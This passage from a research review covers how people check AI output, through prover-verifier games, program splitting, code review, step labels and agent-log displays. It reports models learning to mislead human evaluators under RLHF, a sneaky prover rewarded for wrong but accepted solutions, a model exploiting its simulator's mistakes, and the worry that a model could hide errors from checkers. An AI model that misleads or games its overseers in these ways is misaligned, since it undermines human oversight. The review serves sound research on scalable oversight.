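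Work on mathematics has found a larger drawback. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve primary-school maths problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The large model switched between acting as a helpful prover, rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a sneaky prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier learned to tell the two kinds of solution apart. As training progressed, people given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work faster and more accurately. But this prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax.

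Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put this loss at 20 percentage points (60% against 80%). They avoided it by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to be correct, then a "translator" rewrites the finished solution so that it is easier to check and is penalized if it changes the final answer. The pair solved 56.9% of problems, about the same as the solver alone, while a single model trained to do both jobs solved 22.3%. Kim and Lee point out that the single model also could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap. They used small, old models and did not test the rewritten solutions on people.

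These results support Wen and colleagues' approach, in which a model solves the problem first and then splits the solution. The translator has more freedom than a model that splits a program, though, because it only has to keep the final answer. It may drop or fix a faulty step without flagging the change, and the checker would then be reading reasoning that did not produce the answer.

### Training on what people do

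Wen and colleagues changed GPT-4's prompts but did not train the model. They left reinforcement learning for future work. This method has a model produce many outputs and adjusts it towards those that earn a high reward, and the difficulty is choosing the reward.

Human approval is the usual training reward, but it is risky. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with a reward based on human preferences and gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. The models got better at convincing people but not at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about long texts and by 18.3% for programs. A model trained to make splits that people like could similarly learn to make faulty programs look tidy.

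#### Rewarding correct decisions

The closest successor to AssistV replaces approval with measured decisions, though it trains explanations and not splits. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, had people read short social-media posts and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. Every post came with hints such as "Look for em dashes." The method has three stages:

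1. In the first stage, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions with hints from ordinary, untrained models. They were right 51.3% of the time.
2. Shu and colleagues trained a simulator, a set of five small neural networks, to predict from a post and its hints how likely people were to answer "AI" or "human".
3. They trained Qwen 3.6, a model with downloadable weights, to write hints that the simulator expected to lead to correct decisions. The reward was log q, where q is the predicted probability that a person decides correctly. They subtracted penalties for long hints and for straying too far from the original model.

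The logarithm makes the reward most sensitive to changes in q where people are likely to go wrong. A fall in q from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the reward about six times as much as a fall from 0.9 to 0.8.

In a randomised experiment with 1,277 people, those who saw the trained hints were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% for those who saw no hints. Hints from the other methods gave accuracies between 51% and 55%. In a second task, guessing the party of a speaker in the US Congress, the trained hints raised accuracy from 50.7% to 61.7%.

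In one of the other methods, Shu and colleagues collected almost 19,000 choices between two sets of hints and rewarded the model for writing the kind people preferred. People then chose the new hints over the untrained model's 62.2% of the time, but they made the right decision only 54.3% of the time when they used the new hints. Preference was a poor guide to usefulness here, as it had been for splits of programs.

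The simulator serves the same purpose as Wen and colleagues' ranker. Given two sets of hints for one post, it picked the more helpful set 64.1% of the time, or 72.4% when people's accuracy with the two sets differed by at least 25 percentage points. These figures aren't directly comparable with the ranker's 78.1%, because each set of hints was tested on only about four human decisions, so which set scored higher was often a matter of luck.

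More worryingly, the simulator overrated the hints from the model trained to score well on it. It predicted that people would be right 71.2% of the time with these hints, but they were right 63.7% of the time. It did not overrate the hints from the three other trained models. A model trained against a predictor seems to exploit the predictor's mistakes as well as its knowledge. Wen and colleagues' tests with the ranker could have a milder form of this problem, since the ranker judged splits that it had already chosen.

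The trained hints also helped partly by steering readers towards the right answer. For AI-written posts, 81.4% of them pointed to features that people associate with AI, compared with less than 40% for the other methods. Another model in the study, trained to classify the posts itself, was right 85.6% of the time, so people would have done better to accept its answers. But a checker who is supposed to catch a model's mistakes needs help that still works when the model is wrong. AssistV comes closer to measuring this, because Wen and colleagues' test used programs that GPT-4 had got wrong.

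#### Replacing people with a model

Human decisions are hard to collect, so Shu and colleagues tried having Qwen 3.6 make all 21,263 decisions in place of the volunteers. With hints trained on these decisions, people were right only 55.2% of the time. Qwen was too good at the task for its decisions to show much about where people go wrong. It was right 76.4% of the time even with the untrained hints, which had hardly helped people.

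Kirchner and colleagues had more success with a verifier that used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were hard to follow. A weak stand-in for a human reader may therefore be better than a strong one, although training became unstable when the verifier used only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power.

An earlier attempt brought small gains. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, counted an explanation as useful if a person answered a question wrongly before reading it and correctly afterwards. Fewer than one in five explanations met this standard. The researchers then trained a model with an automatic score based on how well an explanation helped another model answer related questions. Useful explanations became 2% more common, and misleading ones became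 4% less common.

Machines have also provided the reward for splitting prose. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trains a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to divide text into claims, and measures how accurately a larger model then verifies them. Accuracy averaged 71.4% across six test settings, with true and false claims weighted equally, which was higher than with the other splitting methods compared. Machine checkers and people may need different splits, so this figure can't be used in place of AssistV.

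#### Learning from ordinary use

Cost is probably the main obstacle to combining these approaches and training splits directly on human repairs. Wen and colleagues paid programmers $30 an hour. If each of Shu and colleagues' 21,263 decisions were instead a half-hour repair, collecting the data would take more than 10,600 hours and cost about $319,000 at that rate.

People who already use coding tools produce similar data for free. Cursor, a coding tool company, trains its Composer model on how users respond to it and can release a new version about every five hours. In a comparison with the previous version, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant without such responses. It uses text that people wrote themselves and assumes they would have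 accepted the same text as a suggestion.

Neither kind of data shows whether anyone checked the code. An edit can stay in a program because it is right or because nobody has noticed the mistake, and Cursor warns that models are good at exploiting flaws in a reward. Wen and colleagues could tell correct code from unnoticed mistakes because they had hidden tests to run on every version.

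## Repairing programs part by part

Wen and colleagues tested whether their learned splits helped people by having 30 Python programmers, most of them college students, repair GPT-4's failed programs for 30 contest problems. The 11 experts could solve problems that LeetCode, a website for practising programming, rates as hard, and six of them had won olympiad medals. The 19 non-experts could solve medium problems but hardly any hard ones. The repairs took 177 hours in all.

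Each programmer worked on randomly assigned problems they had not seen before. For each problem, they got a few sample tests and GPT-4's program, either unsplit or split by the complexity rule, a plain prompt or the learned method. The instructions were to make use of any functions, for instance by reading the overall logic before the details and testing functions separately.

The table below shows how many repaired programs passed every hidden test (strict accuracy) and how much faster people worked with the learned splits.

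| Programmers | Unsplit | Learned splits | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 9 of 30 (30.0%) | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 3.3 times |
| Experts | 17 of 30 (56.7%) | 27 of 30 (90.0%) | 2.4 times |

The paper's abstract describes the non-experts' gain as "33.3% more problems", meaning a rise of 33.3 percentage points, from 30.0% to 63.3%. The non-experts therefore repaired more than twice as many programs. With the learned splits, they did about as well as experts without the splits.

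The speed-up for non-experts is based on the time their programs took to pass an average of 68% of test cases, which fell from 40 minutes to 12. A program can pass 68% of its tests and still be wrong, so the time to finish the repairs may not have fallen by the same factor.

Both gains are statistically significant, but 30 problems are too few to estimate their size precisely. A standard calculation that treats each repair as independent gives a 95% range of about 10 to 57 percentage points for the non-experts' gain in strict accuracy, and 13 to 54 for the experts'.

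Wen and colleagues also tested whether people do better by repairing GPT-4's programs or by writing their own. On 18 problems that GPT-4 had failed, people got better results in less time by repairing its program. On ten problems that GPT-4 had solved, non-experts who started from scratch also got every program right, but they needed 25 minutes on average.

### What helped people find the bugs

Wen and colleagues read the records of the repairs and the programmers' critiques, and found three features of a split that seemed to help.

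One approach was to separate the boundary conditions from the rest of the program, as in the stone and pirate programs. These conditions usually involve simpler logic, so people can check them quickly.

The learned method also tended to make simpler subtasks out of code that people find hard to follow, such as nested loops, binary search and dynamic programming (which builds an answer from stored answers to smaller problems). In one program, the bug was in a short function called `calculate_participants`, so people had little code to understand before they could fix it.

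The third was making the overall logic visible. One program for a problem about doors had the functions `toggle_doors` and `toggle_single_door`. A reader can tell from these names that the program deals with each door separately. The doors in the problem affect one another, so she can see that the approach is wrong before she reads either function's code.

Names help in this way only if they describe steps in solving the problem. One program used as a training example looks for the smallest number of operations needed to put a list of numbers in non-decreasing order. The worse split has functions with names like `update_bounds`, `is_valid_state` and `update_dp_table`, which describe the program's bookkeeping. The better split has `is_non_decreasing`, which tests whether a given number of operations is enough. A reader can work out what this function should return for a small list without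 knowing the code.

Nobody varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell from the trial which of them mattered most. Part of the gain could also be due to documentation, because the functions in the split programs came with written descriptions of their purpose, inputs and outputs, while the unsplit programs had few comments or none. Documentation is unlikely to explain all of the gain, since the two simpler kinds of split also came with descriptions and people did better with the learned splits.

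### Why easy problems gained little

Wen and colleagues compared easy problems, which non-experts had repaired in less than 25 minutes, with hard ones, which had taken them more than 40. Splitting made little difference on the easy problems but a large one on the hard problems. This fits the simple model from earlier, in which each part adds a fixed overhead. Someone who can keep a whole program in her head saves little effort when it is split, and she still has to read the parts.

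The way the researchers sorted the problems may exaggerate the contrast, though. A repair can take more than 40 minutes because the problem is hard or because the person repairing the program was slow or unlucky. If the researchers sorted the problems by how long the unsplit programs took to repair, as seems likely, some of the "hard" problems would have gone faster the second time however the programs were split.

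### What the trial leaves open

The non-experts in the trial were still fairly good programmers. Wen and colleagues did not test beginners or people who can't program, and good function names may not much help someone who can't read the functions.

Every program in the trial was wrong, and the programmers could see from the hidden tests when they had fixed one, so they never had to decide whether a program was correct. Someone without such tests may stop too early or keep looking for bugs in a correct program.

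Wen and colleagues also used programs with ordinary bugs rather than subtle errors that people tend to overlook, which they name as a limitation. This limitation matters more if a model has learned to mislead its checkers, because it could then put its errors where splitting the program neatly into parts would not draw attention to them.

GPT-4 often missed special cases or misunderstood the problem, but today's models may fail in other ways. They write much longer programs, in which the mistakes could lie in how distant parts work together, and a list of well-named functions might help less with those mistakes. But the trial's gains were largest for the programs that took longest to repair, which is some reason to expect splitting to be useful for longer programs.

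### AI checkers with the same splits

Wen and colleagues also gave the programs to AI checkers. GPT-4 tried to repair its own programs for 120 problems from APPS and 96 from Code-Contests. Its repairs to unsplit programs did not increase the number that passed every test. With the learned splits, that number rose from 22 to 26 on APPS and from 6 to 12 on Code-Contests.

The other task was "discrimination", which means judging whether a program is correct. GPT-4 scored 10.2% on APPS with unsplit programs and 42.9% with learned splits. On Code-Contests, it scored 26.7% and 62.5%. GPT-3.5-turbo's score rose from 6.1% to 22.4% when it judged GPT-4's programs for APPS.

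The scores look oddly low, because a checker that guessed at random would be right half the time. The paper does not define the score, but it is probably the share of faulty programs that the checker recognised as faulty. GPT-4 had got 98 of the 120 APPS programs wrong, and most of the APPS scores match a whole number out of 98. For example, 10.2% is 10 out of 98, and 42.9% is 42 out of 98. Two of the Code-Contests scores don't fit this reading. If it is right, GPT-4 accepted 88 of its 98 faulty programs when they were unsplit.

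This kind of score doesn't count false alarms, so a checker that rejected every program would get 100%. The splits may have made GPT-4 better at spotting errors or just more likely to reject programs, and we can't tell which from the scores.

AI checkers have improved a lot since then. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers correctly rejected programs with planted bugs 3,643 times, and their explanations identified the bug in 99.5% of those reviews. This figure excludes buggy programs that the reviewers accepted. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) reports that reviewers sometimes describe a defect and accept the code anyway. At one setting, Anthropic's Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches (small changes to existing code) but named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A person who read the comments as well as the verdicts could have caught those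 16.

### When functions make checking slower

Splitting a program into functions does not always save time. Wang, Neubig and Fried (2024), in *TROVE*, had six people judge whether programs gave correct answers to 100 questions about tables from Wikipedia. The programs were short, and people took less than a minute over each. They came in three versions:

- The first used only basic operations, such as selecting a row or subtracting two numbers.
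- The second used functions that the model had invented for that one question.
- The third used functions from a small shared toolbox, which the model had built up as it worked through many questions.

| Version | Correct judgements | Seconds per program |
|---|---|---|
| Basic operations | 77% | 25.5 |
| One-off functions | 88% | 30.7 |
| Shared functions | 87% | 17.5 |

One-off and shared functions both made people's judgements about ten percentage points more accurate. The "13%" in the paper's abstract is the same gain in relative terms. But compared with basic operations, people took 20% longer with one-off functions and 31% less time with shared ones.

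Suppose a question asks for a rate of change. A program made of basic operations has to find two rows, read a number from each, subtract and divide, and it can easily pick the row for 2015 when it needs 2016. A function called `calc_rate_of_change` makes the program much shorter, but the checker has to make sure that the function does what its name suggests. She can check a function from a shared toolbox once and trust it in later programs, but if the model invents a new function for every question, she has to check each one. Over the full set of 4,344 questions, the one-off method produced 537 functions, while the shared toolbox ended up with 11.

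The functions in Wen and colleagues' trial were also one-off, but people worked faster with them, probably because the programs were longer. Spending five more seconds reading a function slows people noticeably when checking a whole program takes 25 seconds, but hardly matters when a repair takes 40 minutes.

The TROVE study had only six participants, and its averages hide large differences between them. One was faster with one-off functions than with basic operations, contrary to the general pattern. Each method also produced its own programs, so the three versions may have contained different mistakes, unlike the splits in Wen and colleagues' trial.

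The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. In the paper's main tests, which used a small CodeLLaMA model, only 17% to 21% of the programs for these questions gave the right answer. If the six people checked programs by that model, someone who rejected every program would have been right about 80% of the time, better than the six did with basic operations.

### Splitting changes for review

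Professional programmers mostly check changes to existing code, often without a failing test that shows a problem. The experiment by di Biase and colleagues is closer to this situation. Reviewers who saw the change split into parts raised fewer false alarms, but they found no more defects and were not significantly faster.

The drop in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the researchers tested several outcomes and did not adjust for the number of tests, so a single result at this level could be luck. Recordings of the reviewers' screens suggest a reason for the drop. Reviewers who got the change in two parts spent more effort on the surrounding code, opening related files and following calls from one function to another. Among those who got it in one piece, half of the false alarms came from people who went straight from the purpose of the change to a verdict on it.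 One of these reviewers complained that a loop never used its variable, a mistake that a second look might have prevented, since the variable controlled how often the loop ran and a comment in the code explained this.

People who got two parts also suggested more improvements (19 compared with 7), but the difference was not significant. Both groups understood the purpose of the change about equally well. An earlier study by Tao and Kim (2015) was more favourable to splitting changes. According to di Biase and colleagues' summary, students in that study did better on review tasks when unrelated changes came separately, and took about the same time.

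Together with Wen and colleagues' trial, these results suggest that splitting helps people locate a known fault more than it helps them notice an unknown one. The comparison is loose because the two experiments also differ in the size of the code and the quality of the splits. A change of 100 lines may be too small to benefit much from splitting.

A larger experiment supports the idea that complicated code leads to worse decisions. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 people reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to it. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex. Telling them that an AI or a person had written the revision had no clear effect. However, the experiment compared simple code with complex code, not split programs with unsplit ones. A split program has simpler functions, but it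 still does everything the original did, and the reader also has to understand how the functions fit together.

### Large changes written by AI

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI, measured in pull requests. Pull requests are proposed changes that colleagues review before they become part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

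The company got close to its target after ten months, by which time AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The additional pull requests were larger than before, so the increase did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces. Each reviewer had about twice as many to review, and people increasingly approved them without comment. Automated reviewers soon reviewed more of the changes than people did.

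Despite this, developers did not have to undo or fix changes more often after release. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the mistakes that people no longer looked for, or the AI's code was good enough to need less checking. Some mistakes may also not have come to light by the end of the study. He and colleagues could not run a randomised trial, so they can't say exactly how much of the change was due to AI.

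The Bloomberg team that used an agent for small improvements limited its reviewing work more directly. Williams and colleagues describe how a team member started the agent by hand for each new change, so the team controlled how many changes it had to review.

#### Reviewing a change in layers

For bigger jobs, programmers can divide a change into a series of pull requests, each of which builds on the one before. GitHub, the most widely used site for hosting and reviewing code, now supports this directly, as it announced in GitHub's *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (2026). A second article, GitHub's *Turn one giant AI-generated pull request to a reviewable stack*, gives an example in which AI agents add product search to a shopping assistant. As a single pull request, the change has 1,721 lines. The article divides it into four layers:

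1. a catalogue of product data
2. a search service that uses the catalogue
3. a chat assistant that answers from the search results
4. the product cards that the customer sees

Each layer comes with a few questions for its reviewer. The catalogue's reviewer checks whether the data has the right types and whether the program validates it. The chat assistant's reviewer checks whether every answer comes from a real search result and what happens when the search fails. Different people can review different layers, so a designer can judge the product cards without studying the database.

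GitHub recommends reading the stack from the top down, to see what the change is for, and then reviewing it from the bottom up, because each layer depends on those below it. So if a reviewer finds a fault in the catalogue, the developer has to carry the correction up through the other three layers. The site blocks the merge until this is done, then runs the automatic tests again. But a reviewer who has already approved the chat assistant may have relied on the old catalogue. The tests only cover problems that someone thought to test for, so she may need to review the assistant again.

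GitHub's article is a guide to its own product and gives no measurements of whether people review stacks faster or find more defects in them.

*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses an AI agent to decide where the layers should begin and end. The agent inspects the existing code and proposes an ordered series of smaller changes. Software then checks whether the program runs at each stage, and the agent uses the results to revise how the changes are grouped and ordered. Simpler methods split a change by file or by block of edited lines, which can easily separate a function from the code it needs. When every stage runs, a reviewer can try each one before moving on to the next.

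#### Grouping by what calls what

Files are a poor guide to which pieces of code belong together. *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) examined 15 pull requests and found 110 cases in which a reader had to understand one changed function to make sense of another that called it. In 58 of them, the two functions were in different files.

Their tool therefore groups changed functions by the calls between them. It starts with a function that no other changed function calls, then shows the functions that this one calls, then the functions that those call, and so on. This produces a set of short trees that a reviewer can read from the top. The method works best when the changed functions are closely connected. In about 40% of a larger sample of 7,490 pull requests, more than half of the changed functions had such connections. In a typical pull request, only 30% did.

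Seven developers each reviewed one pull request with the tool and another in GitHub's usual view. They found it easier with the tool to see what a change was about and to move between related functions. One used the trees as a table of contents. Another developer, working in GitHub's view, looked for a function for some time and gave up.

The grouping also confused some developers. A function that two trees need appears in both, and one developer couldn't tell whether the repetition was in the code or came from the tool. Another thought some changes were missing, because the tool attaches code outside any function to whichever function uses it most. A checker in that position can't be sure she has seen everything, and that assurance is one of the main benefits a split should give her.

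The study can't show whether grouping leads to better reviews, because Gyawali and colleagues told the developers that they were interested in how people made sense of a change, and did not count the defects the developers found. The developers were also new to both codebases, and grouping may be less useful to someone who already knows the code.

#### Comparing the change with the request

The parts of a change contain only what the AI wrote, so someone who checks every part can still miss what the AI left out. Meta's system in *From Code Review to Code Critique* also compares the change with what the developer asked for. One model infers the developer's aims from the conversation with the coding agent and from related documents, without seeing the code. Another model writes a numbered list of what the code does. The system compares the two and gives the change a worse score if it leaves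 out something the developer wanted or adds something risky that nobody requested.

On 118 changes, these scores agreed closely with people's ratings. When Meta introduced the scores in its review tool, the mismatch between requests and code fell by a further 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. Meta has attributed no defects to the changes that developers reviewed themselves with the system, though a defect would be counted only if someone noticed it and traced it back to the change.

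A comparison of this kind could catch the missing case in the stone program if the list of aims included what to do when the stones don't divide evenly. The contest problem includes this requirement explicitly, but developers often leave such requirements out, so a model has to guess them before it can detect that the code doesn't meet them.

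## Checking reasoning and data analysis step by step

A checker can often run a function on its own, but a step in an argument usually makes sense only after the steps before it. She therefore checks the steps in order, corrects the first wrong one, and has everything that depends on it redone.

For example, a bathroom floor is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, and each tile measures 6 inches. What is its area in square feet? The question comes from GSM8K, a collection of primary-school maths problems. Suppose a model answers as follows (the mistake is invented):

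1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
2. 60 inches is 6 feet.
3. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches, or 10 feet.
4. The area is 6 × 10 = 60 square feet.

Step 2 is wrong, because 60 inches is 5 feet. Step 4 gives the wrong area only because it uses the 6 from step 2. Once the checker corrects step 2, she or the model can redo step 4 and get 50. Step 3 doesn't use step 2, so it can stay as it is.

To repair the whole answer, she has to keep checking after step 2, since step 3 could contain a separate mistake and the new step 4 could introduce another.

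### Labelling steps to train models

AI developers have used this kind of checking on a large scale to train models. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of a model's solutions to competition maths problems as good, bad or neutral, stopping at the first bad one. Without an answer key, people have to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, so recording where it is takes little extra work.

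The researchers used the labellers' roughly 800,000 labels to train a model that scores solutions. When this model chose among many attempts at each test problem, it picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

Developers have since looked for cheaper labels. *Math-Shepherd*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), replaces the labellers with a model that finishes the solution several times from a given step. If few of these attempts reach the known answer, the step is probably bad. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that such labels worked less well than labels from people or from a language model acting as a judge. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried rewarding individual steps when training its R1 model in 2025 but gave up,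 partly because it was hard to define a step or tell whether one was correct. It rewarded correct final answers instead.

Training on final answers requires problems with known answers, and so does the method in *Math-Shepherd*. Someone who asks for a new data analysis has no known answer to compare the result with, so they still have to check the steps.

### How the layout affects checking

The way steps look on the screen seems to affect how well people check them. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, analysed the answers of 125 students at two American universities. Each student judged ten solutions to GSM8K problems, with no time limit, and said which step was wrong if they thought a solution was incorrect. Each saw all ten in one of four formats:

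- plain text, with the steps in order
- text that appeared one step at a time
- lines of simplified code
- a graph, with quantities as points and calculations as the links between them

The three interactive formats also showed the problem beside the solution, with a summary of the important numbers and a separate colour for each quantity.

| Format | Correct judgements | Wrong step identified | Mean time (seconds) |
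|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

People did significantly better with each interactive format than with plain text, both at judging solutions and at identifying the wrong step. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the interactive formats.

There is no good evidence that the graph saved time. Its advantage over plain text was 6.8 seconds, individual times varied widely, and no two formats differed significantly in time. The paper reports a significant overall difference in time, but it prints the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, finding the wrong step, and time. Three different measures are very unlikely to give identical results, so at least two of these figures are probably copying errors.

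The accuracy figures also need to be read with care, because nine of the ten solutions contained a planted mistake. Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group's score. Zhou and colleagues chose this mix so that everyone would see nine kinds of mistake without getting tired. But each person saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms. The results for finding the wrong step are more convincing, since someone who calls every solution wrong still has to choose among four to seven steps.

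The study is also weak evidence for splitting itself, because the plain version had steps too. It mainly tests layout and interaction. The code format did not hide later steps, yet it did about as well as the text that appeared one step at a time. The features the interactive formats shared, such as the summary and the colours, may therefore have helped more than the gradual reveal.

In the medical study by Villavicencio and colleagues, a diagram of the reasoning did not make people more accurate. A checker who doesn't know whether a medical claim is true can't find out by studying how it connects to the next one. The maths students had an easier job because everything they needed was on the screen and they could do the sums themselves.

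### When the reasoning runs to a hundred steps

Current models often reason at much greater length before they answer than earlier ones did. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for reading this reasoning. The tool divides the text into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one relies on. It checks facts by searching the web, and checks logic with a solver, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises. It shows suspected errors in red and links them to the later steps they affect.

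These links let a checker work backwards from the final answer. One mathematics student did this with a 97-step calculation, following the red links to a step where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. She also found mistakes that the model had later corrected. When a model corrects itself like this, its first error may be harmless, so the checker needs to find the first error that the answer still depends on.

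Another of the tool's test cases was a question about a baseball player's 1977 season. The model recalled a statistic and added that it was not sure. In later steps, it repeated the number as fact, although it had found no new evidence. A checker who read only those later steps would not know that the model had been unsure.

Sixteen people tried the tool and rated it, on average, 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. They did not try any other interface, and the researchers did not report how many errors the participants found, so the ratings don't show that the tool improved people's checking. One participant said that working out the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

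The automatic detector raised many false alarms. In a test on 13 pieces of reasoning, it caught 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. In four of the 13, fewer than one flag in ten was right. About 44% of the false alarms came from the detector wrongly flagging an early step and then flagging later steps that relied on it. A person checking the flags can therefore save time by starting with the earliest one, since clearing it may clear many others.

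The checker often can't see the model's reasoning steps. In March 2026, according to Chen and colleagues, the chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed users only a summary of them.

### Correcting a step in a data analysis

Data analysis offers a better test of the whole procedure, because people can change a step and have the computer redo the rest. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, compared three tools that all used GPT-4 Turbo:

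- The step-by-step tool proposed one step at a time. The user could edit the model's assumptions before it wrote the code for that step.
- The phase-by-phase tool covered the whole task in three phases. The user edited the assumptions about the data, then the plan, then the code.
- The chat tool did the whole analysis at once and took follow-up requests.

Eighteen people who regularly analysed data did two tasks with each tool. The researchers had chosen and altered the tasks so that, without a person's help, all three tools failed in all ten trial runs of each task. One task asked for the five highest-rated Nivea products, but the data listed several Nivea sub-brands and the ratings needed cleaning.

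People felt more in control with the step-by-step and phase-by-phase tools than with the chat tool. They also found it easier to fix mistakes and check results, though the difference for checking only just reached statistical significance. But they did not finish significantly faster, and only seven of the 108 attempts failed, four with the step-by-step tool, two with the phase-by-phase tool and one with the chat tool.

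Success was common partly because the experimenter gave a hint whenever someone declared a task finished with a mistake still in it. The number of hints is therefore a better measure of how well people checked than the success rate. Over 36 tasks with each tool, people needed 13 hints with the chat tool, 10 with the phase-by-phase tool and 8 with the step-by-step tool. These counts favour splitting, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Even with the step-by-step tool, experienced analysts who knew that catching mistakes was their job needed about one hint for every four or five tasks.

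#### The cost of redoing later steps

When a user changed an early step, the tools regenerated all the later steps and discarded any edits she had made to them. The old version remained in a separate tab, but people still began to avoid changing early steps. One user worried about having to reread everything after every small change.

If an analysis has ten steps and the mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, correcting it leaves an average of 4.5 later steps to check again. One participant suggested that the tool should highlight the later steps that a change had made invalid, instead of regenerating everything. In the bathroom example, that would leave step 3 unchanged.

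#### Looking at the data between steps

Participants checked the analyses by reading the code and looking at the intermediate tables it produced. Some code calculated the final result in one step, which left no intermediate tables to inspect, so several participants changed the analysis to make it easier to check. One added a step that displayed a few groups of data to verify by hand.

Seeing the whole dataset helped with other mistakes. One person using the phase-by-phase tool noticed from a column's statistics that some television dramas had the genre "Unknown", and told the model how to handle them. The step-by-step tool made it easier to concentrate on one piece of code, but four people disliked not knowing what step came next.

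### Checking what an agent did

An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser, and leaves a log of its actions. This log is also a list of steps, but it can be extremely long. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents fails, adds that raw logs record what happened without relating it to what the user asked for.

Researchers have tried several ways to make logs easier to read. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, a tool that draws a coding agent's actions as a branching diagram and shows failed actions in red. Twenty people used it to answer questions about what an agent had done and where it had gone wrong. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a similar test with eight people.

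Two other studies asked people to judge the agent's answer. The tool in *HANSEL* (2026) picks out the web pages that an answer relies on and highlights the relevant passages. On average, it picks out about two of the five pages that the agent visited. Fourteen people used it to check eight answers, four of which were wrong, and could correct an answer before submitting it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) added a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions to the log. Twelve people judged whether answers were correct.

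| Study | Task | Accuracy, usual display | Accuracy, new display | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Watching to Steering* | Answer questions about a log | 76% | 95% | 100 → 44 |
| *AgentGUI* | Answer questions about a log | 80% | 93% | shorter |
| *HANSEL* | Check and correct an answer | 75% | 82% | 168 → 130 (correct submissions only) |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Judge an answer | 73% | 77% | 233 → 221 |

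The new displays clearly helped people understand the logs. There is much less evidence that they helped people tell whether the answer was right. The last two studies found small gains in accuracy that could be due to chance, but both studies were small and could have missed a modest improvement.

The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published imply that the checklist didn't help people catch more wrong answers, since they caught 13 of the 24 they saw with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which people had rejected with the usual display. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the checklist, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the usual display. People were more confident with HANSEL too.

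#### Why a sensible process misleads people

An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests why people miss wrong answers. They tested three ways of summarising an agent's log. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the three designs, so the comparison is rough. But people often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. For example, a flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website even if it misread the price there.

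A checker who relies on the checklist is trusting the agent's account of its own work, because the researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's log. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick for it.

#### Checking a plan before the agent starts

Some agents show their plan before they start and let the user edit it. Editing the plan is a good way for the user to state preferences, such as buying tickets only from a museum's own website. It is less useful for catching mistakes, because many important choices come up only after the agent has started.

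In one task, an agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of twelve attempts, it couldn't find the youth ticket price and used an estimate. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Reading the plan could hardly have helped them prevent this. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found that involving users in planning did not lead to appropriate trust in the agent.

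People also change their minds about what they want. One user noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably enough. A user can't specify in a plan how much accuracy she will accept once she sees the result.

#### Going back to a wrong action

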